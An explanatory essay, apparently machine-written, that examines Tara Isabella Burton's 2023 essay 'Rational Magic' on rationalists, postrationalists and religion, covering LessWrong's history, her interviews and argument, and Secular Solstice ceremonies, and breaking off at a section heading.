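# Tara Isabella Burton's "Rational Magic": the essay on rationalists, postrationalists and religion, and the replies to it

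## The essay, its author and the community it describes

*Rational Magic* is an essay by Tara Isabella Burton, a New York novelist and writer on religion. The New Atlantis, an American quarterly about science and technology, published it in Spring 2023 (No. 72, pages 3–17). It was online by 17 May 2023, when chavenet linked to it in *New Woo Review*, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter. Burton writes about people who have left the rationalists, a community that grew up in the late 2000s around LessWrong and a few other blogs, and whose members want to think more clearly and act more effectively. Many of those who left, called postrationalists, have taken up ritual, meditation, Tarot or the occult, practices their old friends used to dismiss as "woo". Burton's thesis, stated only in the last pages, is that those who left and those who stayed share a faith that human beings create the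 world as well as receive it, and can become something like gods. She calls this "human godliness".

The word "rationalist" can be confusing because in philosophy it usually means a follower of the school of Descartes and Leibniz. Scott Alexander, one of the community's best-known bloggers, wrote *Why I Am Not Rene Descartes* partly to distinguish the community from that school.

### A theologian's subject

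Burton earned a doctorate in theology at Oxford, with a thesis on artistic creation in French novels about dandies and decadents. In 2017, as she was finishing it, she became the first religion reporter at Vox. She left to complete *Strange Rites: New Religions for a Godless World* (2020), about what Americans replace church with, and followed it with *Self-Made* (2023), a history of the idea that people can create themselves. She gives this account in *An Interview with Tara Isabella Burton*, which the newsletter The Republic of Letters (ROL) ran some time after the essay. She also says there that she is a practising Christian.

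*Strange Rites* already contains an early form of the essay's conclusion. In *Strange Rites in a Spiritual Wilderness*, a review of the book for Genealogies of Modernity, Micah Meadowcroft singled out social justice culture and Silicon Valley futurism as the two movements that Burton thought might become America's civil religion. He wrote that she found in both "a promise of future human divinity", through a perfected society in the first and digital immortality in the second. In *Self-Made* she traced the idea back to the Renaissance. Albrecht Dürer painted himself in 1500 in a pose that artists reserved for Jesus, and the philosopher Pico della Mirandola rewrote Genesis so that God lets Adam choose his own nature.

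In the interview Burton calls the whole pattern "magical transhumanism". Transhumanism ordinarily means the project of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In Burton's version, people also come to believe that they can become divine by harnessing their desire as "an energy of the universe". She thinks this belief is at the core of a shared modern theology, and jokes that *Strange Rites*, *Self-Made* and a history of magic due in 2027 are a trilogy meant to work out what that theology is. *Of memes and magick*, an essay she wrote for Aeon, also in 2023, traces the line from the Hermetica (ancient writings attributed to a mythical sage) through Pico and the occultist Aleister Crowley to the early internet. It mentions the rationalists who have gone "a little woo" in a couple of sentences, alongside TikTok witches and the "meme magicians" of the alt-right.

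"Rational Magic" is a case study for a theory that Burton had largely worked out beforehand. That does not in itself discredit the essay. She did not make up the link between rationality and the occult, though it fit the theory she already had. One of her interviewees volunteers that the two share a wish to become a god. Her religion, which she does not mention in the essay, is also relevant. In Genesis the serpent tempts Eve with the promise of being like God, and Burton ends the Aeon piece on Eve's apple. She is not asking for a return to the Middle Ages, however. She told ROL that she meant *Self-Made* as a warning against prizing choice and desire above everything else, and that defining people by caste or title is "profoundly anti-human".

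### The New Atlantis and the Vulcans

The Ethics and Public Policy Center founded The New Atlantis in 2003, according to InfluenceWatch, when Americans were fighting over cloning and embryonic stem cells. In the journal's statement of aims, *Our Purpose*, its editors ask for science and technology that work "for, not on, human beings". They object to treating science as an oracle that can settle political disputes, and to the dream that scientific progress could solve the human condition. They call the journal nonpartisan and stress that it is not academic. In *Who Is The New Atlantis For?* (2023), a look back at the journal's first twenty years, its editor, Ari Schulman, describes an "anti-Promethean critique" with "a consistent suspicion of utopianism" beneath it. He counts Great Books professors and agrarian conservatives among its readers, but also the programmers of the forum Hacker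 News, who send the site a surge of traffic many times a year.

The journal had criticized the rationalists before. In *Overcoming Bias: Why Not?*, Schulman (2015) followed a colleague who had compared them to Mr. Spock and called them "the Vulcans", after the logical aliens of *Star Trek*. He complained that they expect individuals to perfect reason more or less from scratch, and that they write as if nobody had discussed the subject before them. He also noticed their religious tone, which Burton would later emphasize. A LessWrong manifesto, the "Twelve Virtues of Rationality", ends with a virtue named only as "the Way", which Schulman took to be an unacknowledged borrowing from Eastern mysticism. He thought the movement might well end up discarded as pseudoscience. Burton is much gentler, and she did first-hand reporting. She had been to rationalist gatherings in 2018, and she interviewed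 several of the people she describes.

### From a mailing list to a movement

The rationalist community exists because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, feared that advanced AI would escape human control and wipe out humanity. He ran SL4, a mailing list for transhumanists, where he tried to teach people to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief based on evidence. According to the Alignment Forum's *History of Less Wrong*, the teaching failed. He went quiet to work on AI safety directly but made less progress than he wanted. He then started writing about rationality to teach the reasoning skills that such research requires, hoping to train people who could do it with him.

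In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to a new group blog, Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky posted almost daily. In February 2009 he used those posts to seed LessWrong, which its founders meant from the start to be a community blog. According to Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*, the site opened to other people's posts on 5 March. A year later he began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, or HPMOR, a fan fiction of nearly 700,000 words in which Harry brings the scientific method to Hogwarts. He finished it in March 2015.

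Other writers soon had their own followings. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who uses a pen name, was a regular contributor to LessWrong before he started Slate Star Codex in 2013, according to the EA Forum. He wrote about many subjects on the new blog, and admitted in *The Craft And The Codex* that he seldom covered the practical details of the rationalist craft. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes a steady fall in activity on LessWrong in 2015 and 2016, which led some people to declare the site dead before a new team took over in 2017.

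The community also moved offline. In 2012, members founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley to teach the techniques in workshops, which cost $3,900 a place by the time Schulman wrote. Effective altruism developed alongside the community. Its followers use evidence and arithmetic to decide where a donation or a career will do the most good. In the rationalist community's own census, *2014 Survey Results*, 28.1% of respondents called themselves effective altruists. The overlap matters for reading Burton because two of her disillusioned sources had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism and complain mainly about life there.

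Not all of Yudkowsky's readers adopted his priorities. In the same census, respondents chose the global catastrophe they thought most likely. Engineered pandemics came first, with 20.6%, while 16.2% chose unfriendly AI.

### What the Sequences teach

Yudkowsky's posts from 2006 to 2009 are known as the Sequences because he arranged them by theme to be read in order. An edited version came out in 2015 as the ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. According to the introduction to the online edition, LessWrong's *Rationality*, the posts were the source of formative ideas for LessWrong, CFAR, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and much of effective altruism.

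Rationalists start from the idea that a person's beliefs are a map, the world is the territory, and the map can be wrong. Yudkowsky uses "rationality" in two senses, according to a set of reading notes on the first book, *The Sequences*. Epistemic rationality means making one's beliefs more accurate, and instrumental rationality means getting what one wants. Probability theory is used for the first and decision theory for the second.

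Much of the rest concerns how thinking goes wrong, and the key distinction is between random error and bias. In *Biases*, the introduction to the collection, Bensinger asks the reader to imagine an urn with seventy white balls and thirty red ones. Someone who draws ten and guesses the total from them will often be off, but the misses fall on both sides and cancel out over many tries. If the white balls are heavier and sink to the bottom, anyone who draws from the top will consistently find too many reds, and drawing more from the top will not help. A cognitive bias similarly pushes a person's judgments in the same direction each time, so the remedy is to learn the direction and correct for it.

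Bayes' theorem is a rule for calculating how much new evidence should change the probability of a belief. For example, one urn holds 70% red balls, another holds 30%, and a coin toss decides which is used. Before any draw, the probability that it is the mostly red urn is 50%. If the first ball drawn is red, the probability rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3), or 70%. If that ball is put back and the next draw is also red, it rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), about 84%. Rationalists call this "updating", and the ideal they take from it is to hold beliefs by degrees and let each piece of evidence shift them by the right amount, even when the result is unwelcome.

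Yudkowsky says explicitly that a rational person may feel strongly, provided the feeling fits the facts. Grief over a real loss is rational in his sense, but fear of a danger that does not exist is not. The Sequences are not dry, and Sheon Han, an outside critic who read them with some affection, found "something occultic" about them (Han, in *Rat Traps*).

### Where Burton's primer slips

Burton's short primer on all this is mostly accurate, including the dates for Overcoming Bias, CFAR and Slate Star Codex. But she calls HPMOR Yudkowsky's "primary medium for recruiting people to his cause", describes LessWrong as "his own blog", and never names the Sequences, though he had written them before the first chapter of HPMOR appeared.

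The community's censuses allow a check on the claim about recruiting. *2012 Survey Results* covers 1,195 responses and the 2014 census 1,503.

| Respondents who | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| came through a link | 23.5% | 30.9% |
| came through HPMOR | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| had been there since Overcoming Bias | 22.4% | 14.0% |
| came through a friend | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| had read HPMOR as far as it went | 55.7% | 59.7% |
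| had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 24.9% | 28.4% |

HPMOR brought in about a quarter of the respondents. That is remarkable for fan fiction, but Burton's "primary medium" is too strong. Near the end of the essay she calls HPMOR "perhaps" the rationalists' most effective recruiting text, which is easier to defend. The respondents were volunteers who still used the site, so people who came for Harry Potter and left are missing. HPMOR led some readers to the Sequences. A commenter in *How did you come to find LessWrong* had read Yudkowsky's posts earlier and forgotten them, and only came back and "started devouring the sequences" after reading HPMOR.

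Burton is wrong to treat LessWrong as one man's blog. In the site's 2012 census, 266 people said they had written posts for it. Overcoming Bias did become one man's blog when it passed to Robin Hanson.

Burton's reporting on the postrationalists still holds up, since it rests on interviews and on what people were doing on Twitter years later, but these problems weaken her ending. Her main textual evidence that the rationalists want to be gods is a line about Harry, who "wants to discover the laws of magic and become a god". Yudkowsky gave that ambition to a fictional character, and LessWrong is a forum with hundreds of authors and a large body of non-fiction. The line would come close to a creed if HPMOR were the movement's chief text and LessWrong its author's private blog. About twice as many respondents had kept up with HPMOR as had got through the Sequences, so the novel is decent evidence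 of what rationalists enjoyed, but it is much weaker evidence of what they believed. "The Way", which Schulman had already identified in the same journal, would have supported her argument better.

By leaving out the Sequences, Burton also exaggerates the contrast between the two camps. She describes rationalists who distrust emotion and former rationalists who set out to recover it. But these founding texts permit emotion, so either the community failed to live by them or the people who left were rejecting a cruder doctrine than the one Yudkowsky taught. The interviews suggest that the community failed to live by them, at least at the Centre for Effective Altruism, but Burton never asks which explanation is right.

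## The argument step by step: from disillusionment to the wish to become a god

Burton's argument has five steps, although she does not number them. First, rationalism gave its members a purpose but left them feeling that something was missing. They came to treat that feeling as a sign of a real need. Rationalist institutions and online networks then opened up to woo. The people who took it up wanted what religion does for believers and cared little whether it was true. Finally, they and the rationalists they had left behind share a faith in human godliness. Burton supports the early steps with interviews and first-hand observation, but for the last she relies mostly on her reading of a novel and a remark by one interviewee.

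### Six interviews

In The New Atlantis Burton quotes six people whom she interviewed for the essay.

| Interviewee | How Burton reached them | Starting point | Where they ended up |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vogel" (a pseudonym) | In a Brooklyn bar | Ran a rationalist reading group | Postrationalist |
| Former senior employee, unnamed | Zoom | Centre for Effective Altruism | Burton does not say |
| Tyler Alterman | Phone | Centre for Effective Altruism, as director of growth | "Somewhere in the postrationalist landscape" |
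| Leah Libresco Sargeant | Phone | Center for Applied Rationality, as an employee | Catholic |
| John Vervaeke | Zoom | Academic cognitive science | Academic whom many postrationalists cite |
| @bigmastertroll | Twitter messages | Burton does not say | Postrationalist |

She also reports remarks from two people she does not name. She quotes the blogger David Chapman from his website and the blogger Sarah Perry from a 2016 interview by someone else.

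Only Vogel and Alterman clearly go through every step Burton describes, and Alterman started in effective altruism. Sargeant found a religion and believes it, which is the opposite of what Burton says postrationalists do. Still, two detailed cases and the blogs and Twitter accounts Burton describes are enough to show that some people do go through these steps. Interviews are also a good way to find out why someone changed their mind.

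Burton does not show that the path is common. She writes that "more and more" rationalists were yearning for something else, but gives no figure for how many took it. Her only relevant numbers are follower counts for two pseudonymous Twitter accounts, eigenrobot (43,000) and Zero H. P. Lovecraft (98,000). The second account's owner rejects the postrationalist label, and nobody knows how many of those followers were ever rationalists.

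The other gap is that Burton interviews no leading rationalist. This hardly matters when she describes the people who left, but it is a serious problem when she names a doctrine underlying rationalist thought, because nobody said to hold it gets to respond. The one current rationalist she cites, an unnamed acquaintance, sums up the community's creed as "truth for truth's sake", which does not suggest a wish to become a god.

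### Starved of something

Burton's unnamed source from the Centre for Effective Altruism remembers the 2010s as the most exciting part of his career. He thought he and his colleagues would find out exactly where money should go, and would notice and correct any mistakes. But the centre's attention to things it could count, such as how many students it had steered into approved professions, wore him down. He told Burton that people became less vibrant and that the place felt like "a slightly soulless bureaucracy of good-doing".

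Alterman compares his own time there to a vitamin deficiency. He had assumed that feeling depleted was a necessary part of thinking clearly and saving lives. Then depression and a stress-related stomach illness left him unable to work for some years, and he concluded that he needed the creative pursuits he had dismissed as irrational to function. He also wanted friends he had not screened for their usefulness in preventing human extinction.

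Two former colleagues gave similar accounts of their employer, which is decent evidence about that employer but weaker evidence about rationalism, because people burn out in plenty of jobs where the stakes feel enormous. Burton also has nobody to compare the two with, since she does not talk to anyone who stayed and was happy, or to anyone who left without turning to mysticism.

Vogel fits this part of the story least well. He grew up as a pastor's son in evangelical homeschooling circles and lost his faith as a teenager in Kentucky, in what he calls "a mystical experience", with a vision of God being sacrificed on the altar of truth. He joined the rationalists only after moving to Seattle. So he was already missing something when he arrived, and at most, rationalism failed to replace it.

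### Pica

According to Sargeant, rationalists already called such cravings "pica", after the medical condition in which people eat dirt or other non-foods, often because their diet lacks some nutrient. A rationalist drawn to incense and chanting could therefore take the attraction seriously without believing anything the priest said. Sargeant asks what the hunger is aimed at, and whether a person can "aim it at the right thing".

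Burton concludes that the craving "probably pointed to something worth exploring". The comparison to pica implies something slightly different. People with pica have a real need but crave the wrong thing, such as dirt, and treatment doesn't involve exploring what they crave. By the same reasoning, an urge to cast a love spell might be a good sign of loneliness without suggesting that spells are worth exploring. Alterman lists creative work and friendship as what he had been missing, and neither requires woo.

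The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on a print copy of the essay from The New Atlantis, answered this passage with C. S. Lewis's argument that a man's hunger proves he lives in a world where edible things exist, even though it does not prove he will get any bread. Lewis meant that a longing for God is evidence of God. But the argument assumes that we already know what the hunger is for, and people with pica, who crave things that are not food, get that wrong.

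Alterman makes a bolder claim, that intuition is "an incredibly powerful epistemic tool", meaning a way of finding out what is true. He thinks rationalists neglected it because they considered it woo. People can learn about their own needs from a craving, but not about the rest of the world, so this claim needs separate evidence. A rationalist could test it by writing down hunches and checking how often they come true. Burton describes no case in which someone intuited something true that reasoning had missed. Still, Alterman has kept the rationalists' goal of finding the truth and wants to add to their methods.

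### Tarot, Twitter and the metatribe

Burton's evidence that institutions changed comes from the late 2010s. The programme of a large rationalist gathering in 2018 included a talk on Tarot, and that year she also went to a Secular Solstice in New York. She also cites Leverage Research, a controversial think tank funded by the investor Peter Thiel, which hired many rationalists and effective altruists. Its staff did "intention research", studying how practitioners of bodywork, energy healing or mesmerism might use nonverbal cues to influence the people they work on.

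These examples show curiosity more than conversion. Burton does not report what the Tarot speaker claimed, and a person can use the cards as prompts for reflection without believing they predict anything. A psychologist who thought energy healing was nonsense could still study how healers affect their clients through posture and tone of voice. Burton allows for this when she writes that rationalists were opening up to the benefits of religion, "if not necessarily the truth claims".

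Burton says the change then sped up online, because Twitter's recommendations introduced rationalists to postrationalists and pandemic isolation made people miss meeting in person. Both explanations are plausible, but she offers no evidence for either beyond the timing. In September 2020 Alterman posted a thread announcing the "dawn of the metatribe", a name he took from a podcast by Peter Limberg. He described its members as scientific without scientism, and spiritual without being New Age or traditionally religious. Several of Burton's interviewees knew the thread.

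Burton says that membership in the metatribe is "hardly set in stone" and may include rationalists, postrationalists and accounts that simply post good memes. That is probably an honest description of a Twitter scene, but it complicates her later argument, where she contrasts the metatribe with the rationalists and then says that the two share a doctrine. If some rationalists already belong to the metatribe, some overlap is guaranteed.

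### Religion for its effects

Burton mainly criticizes the postrationalists for caring about what spirituality does for a person while treating its claims to truth as "irrelevant or obsolete". In their model, she writes, a love spell, a church service, an ecstatic dance class and a dose of psychedelic mushrooms all serve the same purpose. Sargeant makes the criticism more sharply by imagining a postrationalist who has read that religious people are more satisfied with life and decides to try religion "like it's recreational drugs".

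The comparison is funny, but it comes from a Catholic convert describing people whose approach to religion she rejects. The postrationalists' own views give it mixed support. The one who tweets as @bigmastertroll fits it best. He thinks that sacredness leads to irrationality and war, and that it was worth giving up some of it for warm homes and less violence, though he and his friends mourn the loss of enchantment. He sums up their project as getting "the sacred without violence". Alterman, however, defends intuition by arguing that it leads to truth, and Vogel gave up Christianity because he no longer found it tenable.

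Jacobs doubted that people would stay committed for long to a practice they did not believe was grounded in truth. If he is right, postrationalist ritual should fade once the novelty wears off. Burton does not follow anyone's practice over time, so her reporting cannot show whether it does.

The charge doesn't fit Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, very well. He is known for the idea of a "meaning crisis", in which modern people no longer understand what they are living for. He blames this partly on a narrowing of reason. He told Burton that ancient writers used *logos* and *ratio* to mean something bound up with practice, ritual and the attempt to become a better person, and that modern people have reduced it to computation. He wants to recover wisdom, which can't be measured the way malaria nets can be counted. He thinks that acquiring it takes a community "willing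 to hang with you for a long time", preferably one with a tradition behind it.

Vervaeke calls the present revival a *re-inventio*, because the Latin *inventio* means both inventing and discovering. Discovering implies that the sacred is already there, so the word would be poor evidence for Burton that her subjects believe they make it up as they go. Vervaeke's demand for long commitment to a tradition is also hard to reconcile with the individualism that Burton finds in the metatribe a page later. She admits that many members want communal practice but complains that they remain more individualistic than they would like to think, which may be true of them but is not what Vervaeke teaches.

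### Is meaning "up to us to decide"?

Burton relies for the underlying theory on Chapman, who has a doctorate in artificial intelligence from MIT and founded and sold a biotech software company. In his web book *Meaningness*, he calls himself a somewhat reluctant Buddhist. He calls his approach to reasoning "meta-rationality", which means using systematic methods while paying attention to the context and purpose that formal rules leave out.

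In *What is "Meaningness"*, a dialogue on LessWrong, Worley explains Chapman's "meaning" as roughly purpose, or the sense of why things matter. Chapman is not talking about the definitions of words. He starts from the experience that such meanings are vague and shifting, a quality he calls nebulosity. In Meaningness' *Preview*, the page Burton quotes, he treats two common views as ways to escape the discomfort of this vagueness: eternalism, the view that everything has a clear and definite meaning even if people fail to perceive it, and nihilism, the view that nothing means anything. Chapman answers that meaning is real but not definite.

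Burton reports this correctly, including his statement that meaning is neither "given by an external force nor a human invention". She then quotes Perry and concludes that, in practice, the precise contours of meaning "are up to us to decide". She goes further in the next sentence, writing that this spirituality rests on the conviction that "reality is downstream of our personal psychological power".

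Chapman rejects that view, which he calls existentialism and defines, on another page of Meaningness, as the stance that meanings are subjective "and so can be chosen at will". He considers it as mistaken and harmful as nihilism. He argues that objective and subjective are not the only options, just as kumquats exist without being either triangular or square, and that meaning is "interactive". Meaningness' *Meaning and meaninglessness* describes it as an interaction that crosses the boundary between a person and the world. A rainbow may illustrate this. It requires sunlight, rain and an observer in the right place, so it does not exist independently of the observer as a rock does, but the observer cannot choose to see it in another part of the sky.

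Burton's summary covers eternalism and nihilism but leaves out existentialism, the position she then attributes to him. The page she drew on introduces the first two, which may explain the omission.

Burton's reading still has some merit. Chapman told a reader, in Meaningness' *Comments on "The emotional dynamics of nihilism"*, that nebulosity allows people freedoms they would not have in a universe with God. His middle position is also hard to grasp. One LessWrong reader, in *What is David Chapman talking about when he talks about "meaning"*, objected that purpose simply seems subjective, which would make existentialism true. If readers like this one come away from Chapman believing that they may choose their meanings, Burton's "in practice" is fair about them, but she needed to give examples of such readers.

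Perry's words do not support the gloss either. She hopes to find ritual "micronutrients or vitamins" and then work out how to supply them as technology changes. On this view, people can choose the forms of the ritual but not the needs it meets, just as sailors needed vitamin C without having chosen to. Alterman's comparison to a deficiency and the comparison to pica also assume a human nature that people have to discover and cannot choose. The nutritional language that Burton collects throughout the essay therefore counts against her conclusion.

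Burton also makes the movement look more unified than it is. Stokdijk's *A Meaningful Article* quotes Andrew Conner, who had discussed Vervaeke's ideas with Chapman. In Conner's summary, Vervaeke thinks people have lost something essential and must rebuild it, while Chapman thinks they never lost it, only buried it under centuries of bad philosophy. Burton describes the metatribe's project as partly one of recovery, which fits Vervaeke's view much better than Chapman's.

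### The wish to become a god

Burton concludes that rationalists and postrationalists both believe in human godliness, with people creating the world as well as receiving it. She describes their shared doctrine as a liberal faith in human potential, joined to an awareness that imagination "actively shapes" the world. Their goals differ, as the rationalists wanted to abolish bias and death, while the postrationalists are more likely to want to experience oneness.

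The difficulty is the word "shapes". People shape the world when they drain a marsh or invent a vaccine, and hardly anyone denies it. They also shape it by persuading one another, as when a sound bank collapses because enough depositors believe it will. Chaos magick, one of the occult schools Burton mentions, claims much more. Its practitioners treat belief as a tool, adopting and dropping beliefs for their effects, and many think that focused will can change events directly. Burton says that in such schools it is difficult to tell the power to persuade from the outright supernatural. That may be true for a chaos magician, but a rationalist can easily tell them apart, because "the map is not the territory" means that beliefs about the world are separate from the world itself.

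Wanting to end death by technology therefore differs from believing that the will shapes reality, and in one respect it is the opposite. A farmer who digs an irrigation canal and a neighbour who performs a rain dance both want wet fields, but the farmer digs because he thinks that wanting has no effect on the weather. At the Solstice that Burton attended, the hope was to support research that might prolong life, which would be unnecessary if imagination could prolong it.

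Burton's other example, Traditionalism, is worse for her case. Traditionalists who follow the French writer René Guénon believe that a single ancient truth lies behind the world's religions and that modern people have lost it, so they are trying to receive a truth rather than create one.

Burton has a better case if wanting to become a god is about ambition. Rationalists can share the magician's goal while disagreeing completely about how the world works, and the desire to escape the limits of the human condition is common among them. But living indefinitely is a more modest wish than becoming a god, since someone who never aged could still die in an accident. In chapter 39 of HPMOR, Harry defends immortality to Dumbledore as the extension of an ordinary wish. His mock proof is that he wants to live one more day, tomorrow he will want the same, and so by induction he wants to live forever.

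### What Harry wants

Burton gives no chapters for her two quotations from HPMOR. The one about the distant future comes from chapter 45, where Harry faces a Dementor, which he has understood to be death itself. He thinks of humanity's descendants spread among the stars, who will weep when they are old enough to learn that death once existed. Burton writes that "Yudkowsky tells us" this, although it is Harry's thought at the most heroic moment of his story so far. Few readers would doubt that Yudkowsky shares the feeling. But Harry imagines a future in which nobody dies, and he says nothing there about anyone becoming divine.

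The image returns near the end of the book. Harry has just killed a circle of Death Eaters with a web of carbon nanotubes too thin to see, and Voldemort lies helpless in front of him. Harry looks up at the stars and asks himself what the children's children's children would want. He decides to do no more harm than he has to, even to Voldemort, because needless suffering would add to the sorrows of ancient Earth. By then he has also sworn a magical vow that prevents him from risking the destruction of the world and obliges him to consult Hermione about certain dangers. Burton is right that reason gives Harry extraordinary power, but Yudkowsky also restrains how he uses it.

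The other quotation, about Harry's wish to become a god, is better evidence for Burton's argument. It fits Harry, who is both clever and arrogant. But Yudkowsky warned at the start of chapter 1, "Not everything the protagonist does is a lesson in wisdom". In *HPMOR*, a 2025 interview about the novel, he told Gretta that Harry was Yudkowsky at eighteen with "all the brakes taken off", and he counted the missing brakes among Harry's flaws. The interview suggests that the young Yudkowsky did have something of Harry's ambition, but that the older one does not hold it up as a model.

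The magic in the novel could have given Burton a more interesting argument. A reader in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 20* noticed that Harry improves two spells by ignoring what wizards believe and concentrating on his own beliefs. Dementors also respond to what people expect of them. In those scenes, mind does affect reality. But Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* also has a chapter called "The Scientific Method", in which Harry investigates whether a spell depends on the wizard or on the universe. The chapter's background is the cautionary tale of N-rays, a supposed radiation that physicists in the early 1900s saw because they expected to see it. Harry learns that the words have to be exactly right, whatever the caster thinks of them. Where his own beliefs do help, he thinks this is because they are closer to the truth than other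 wizards' beliefs.

Outside the novel, Burton supports the idea of a shared wish by quoting Vogel, who told her that "the implicit desire to become a god" runs through Nietzsche, hermeticism and modern rationality. Vogel is half right about Nietzsche. The madman who announces the death of God in *The Gay Science* does ask whether his listeners must now become gods themselves. But Jacobs objected to Vogel's finding hope in Nietzsche, who called hope the worst of evils because it prolongs human torment. Vogel has some standing to speak about the rationalists, as a former organiser of a reading group. However, people may have an "implicit" desire without admitting it, and Burton gives no way to tell a rationalist who secretly wants to be a god from one who only wants not to die.

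Chapman, whom Burton calls a "foundational" postrationalist writer, does not share the technological half of the dream. He considers artificial intelligence harmful and risky, and says that promises of a utopia from it "lack any specific substance". Burton later gave a talk, *The Lost Word*, with "Reality-Creation" in its subtitle. That phrase suits the magicians she studies far better than it suits Chapman, because he denies in his web book that people can choose what things mean.

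## Are the rationalists a religious movement? Ritual, magic and belief about AI

In The New Atlantis, Burton attributes a "doctrine" and a "profound faith" to the rationalists, though she never says outright that rationalism is a religion. Whether those words fit depends on what counts as a religion. Some scholars define religion by its function, which is to give life meaning, tie believers into a community and supply rituals. Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, is the usual model for this approach. Others define religion by its content, as the anthropologist Edward Tylor did in 1871 when he described it as belief in spiritual beings.

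The rationalists are not a religious movement if judged by their teachings, which include no gods or spirits. One LessWrong commenter called the rejection of faith an "unofficial litmus test for full membership". The test cannot be very strict, though, because the comment was a reply to *General thoughts on secular solstice* (Heninger, 2024), in which a Christian suggests improvements to the community's winter ceremony.

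The rationalists easily meet a functional definition of religion, but so do many other groups. Burton used this definition in 2018, in Religion News Service's *'Hacking the good' from religion at a secular solstice*. She cited the historian of religions Mircea Eliade, who held that religion separates the sacred from the profane, and observed that book clubs, fitness classes, internet fandoms and fetish communities also set special times and places apart. We learn little about the rationalists from a definition that also covers fitness classes. Eliade himself would probably have excluded those classes, because nobody claims that a gym belongs to a different order of reality from everyday life, as he thought the sacred did.

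The functional definition of religion is more useful when treated as a matter of degree. The rationalists hold a yearly ceremony with its own hymns, which serves more of the functions of a church than a fitness class does.

### Burton's two accounts of the candles

Raymond Arnold, a web developer who had left Catholicism for humanism, held the first Secular Solstice in a New York apartment in December 2011. According to Secular Solstice, the organisers' website, about twenty friends lit oil lamps, plasma balls and imitation lightsabers, then put them out until a single candle remained. They told stories about a cold universe and the people who had worked to make it less cold. Then they put out the candle, spent a moment together in darkness, and relit the lights while singing about a brighter tomorrow.

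Burton went to the New York ceremony in 2018 and wrote about it for Religion News Service within days. About a hundred people in a midtown theatre turned to the four points of the compass to consecrate the room, and later stood up and called out "I am here". They extinguished LED candles one by one while reflecting on death and on life in a world without inherent meaning. They also sang "Here Comes the Sun" and songs in praise of scientific progress. One singer listed the ways his body would be destroyed after death, and finished with a verse about how science might defeat death. Burton called the ceremony "alternately bleak and optimistic".

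Her retelling in The New Atlantis five years later is much bleaker. She calls the ceremony a non-theistic Hanukkah and writes that the candles represented "the snuffing out of superstitions". She leaves out the songs. In this version, the evening would have culminated in darkness if one candle had not stayed lit, and the only hope she mentions is "quixotic" research into prolonging life.

The new explanation, that the candles stood for superstitions, does not fit the ceremony. The darkness would then represent the triumph of reason, and relighting the candles would bring the superstitions back. Someone in New York may have explained them that way, since a ritual object can have several meanings. But Burton's earlier report is more reliable, because she wrote it while her memory was fresh and it agrees with what the organisers say about darkness and death.

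The cut also left her without some good evidence. A LessWrong user called Screwtape (2026), in *Secular Solstice Roundup 2026*, describes a typical ceremony as moving from light through night to dawn, and sums up the dawn in one line: "There is light in the universe, and it is us." In John's Gospel, Jesus calls himself the light of the world. The line therefore gives strong support to a theologian arguing that rationalists put humanity in God's place, although in Matthew's Gospel Jesus calls his followers the light of the world too. But Screwtape uses "light" in a fairly down-to-earth sense, giving as examples electric heaters, grocery stores and the lightbulb, all of which people made by finding out how things work.

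### "The last Solstice"

The ceremony has since spread across North America and to Britain, New Zealand and Russia. The one in the San Francisco Bay Area on 6 December 2025 supports the religious reading more strongly than anything Burton saw. Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* describes nearly 500 people in a Berkeley theatre, with a live band and a 28-person choir named after Thomas Bayes. The chandeliers dimmed a little with each sombre song or speech. Then Arnold, sitting in the dark on the edge of the stage, told the audience in a breaking voice, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He meant that AI might soon wipe out humanity, and that this could be "the last Solstice".

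After that the lights gradually rose. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, read an adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living under the threat of atomic war. Yudkowsky stood up in the audience and said that "going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue". In *Little Echo*, the blogger Zvi (2025) agreed with Arnold about the odds but also heard defiance. It reminded him of "I believe that we will win", the slogan from the US football team's 2014 World Cup campaign, though he pointed out that the team had not won. The evening closed with a song in which people leave Earth and wave goodbye to the dying sun.

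Many people involved describe the event in religious terms. Arnold has called himself a "village priest", and one of the choir's directors compared the gathering to "a pilgrimage season", with friends travelling from Paris and Berlin. One attendee had worried that an evening about AI would put off newcomers, but decided afterwards, "That service was for us."

The resemblance to a church is weaker in matters of belief. Many churches recite a creed together, but Arnold wrote in *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025) that he expected fewer than a quarter of his audience to share his pessimism. A week earlier, in *Future Proofing Solstice*, he said that many of them did not care about AI at all. He had put the chance of doom above 50% since about 2022. He thought he should either find a healthy way for 500 people to ask whether humanity would survive, or admit from the stage that he did not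 know how and leave the question alone. His list of goals, in another copy of *Follow-through on Bay Solstice*, includes facing the possibility that humanity will not survive, without urging others to believe it.

He also warned that organisers should not use a ceremony with "a somewhat-hypnotic arc" to shape what people believe. It is a good rule, but he may have broken it unintentionally, because some people will be persuaded when a founder sits in the dark and tells his community, close to tears, that they will probably die. As a precaution, Arnold held three rehearsals to which he tried to invite people likely to dislike the theme, and he rewrote a speech with one of them shortly before the doors opened. He also looked for a speaker who did no work on AI risk and was at peace with that, but did not find one.

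Some people walked out halfway, before the parts Arnold had written to help them. A small minority of those who gave feedback felt "alienated" or "annoyed". One person who did not attend complained that rationalists were fixated on pessimism and that the ceremony had become a contest in making the audience cry. Arnold apologised to anyone he had hurt and promised them a refund.

He does not want to repeat the experiment and thinks an annual ceremony about extinction would be "a bad mistake". Other organisers have taken different approaches. In 2024 Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, led a ceremony about the daily lives of people who do not expect to shape the future. The Bay Area held a summer version on 20 June 2026, advertised in *Bay Summer Solstice 2026* (2026) as including a march to the sea with singing and drumming. New York's next winter ceremony is on 19 December 2026, according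 to Screwtape, and Boston's is on 2 January.

### Wonder without the supernatural

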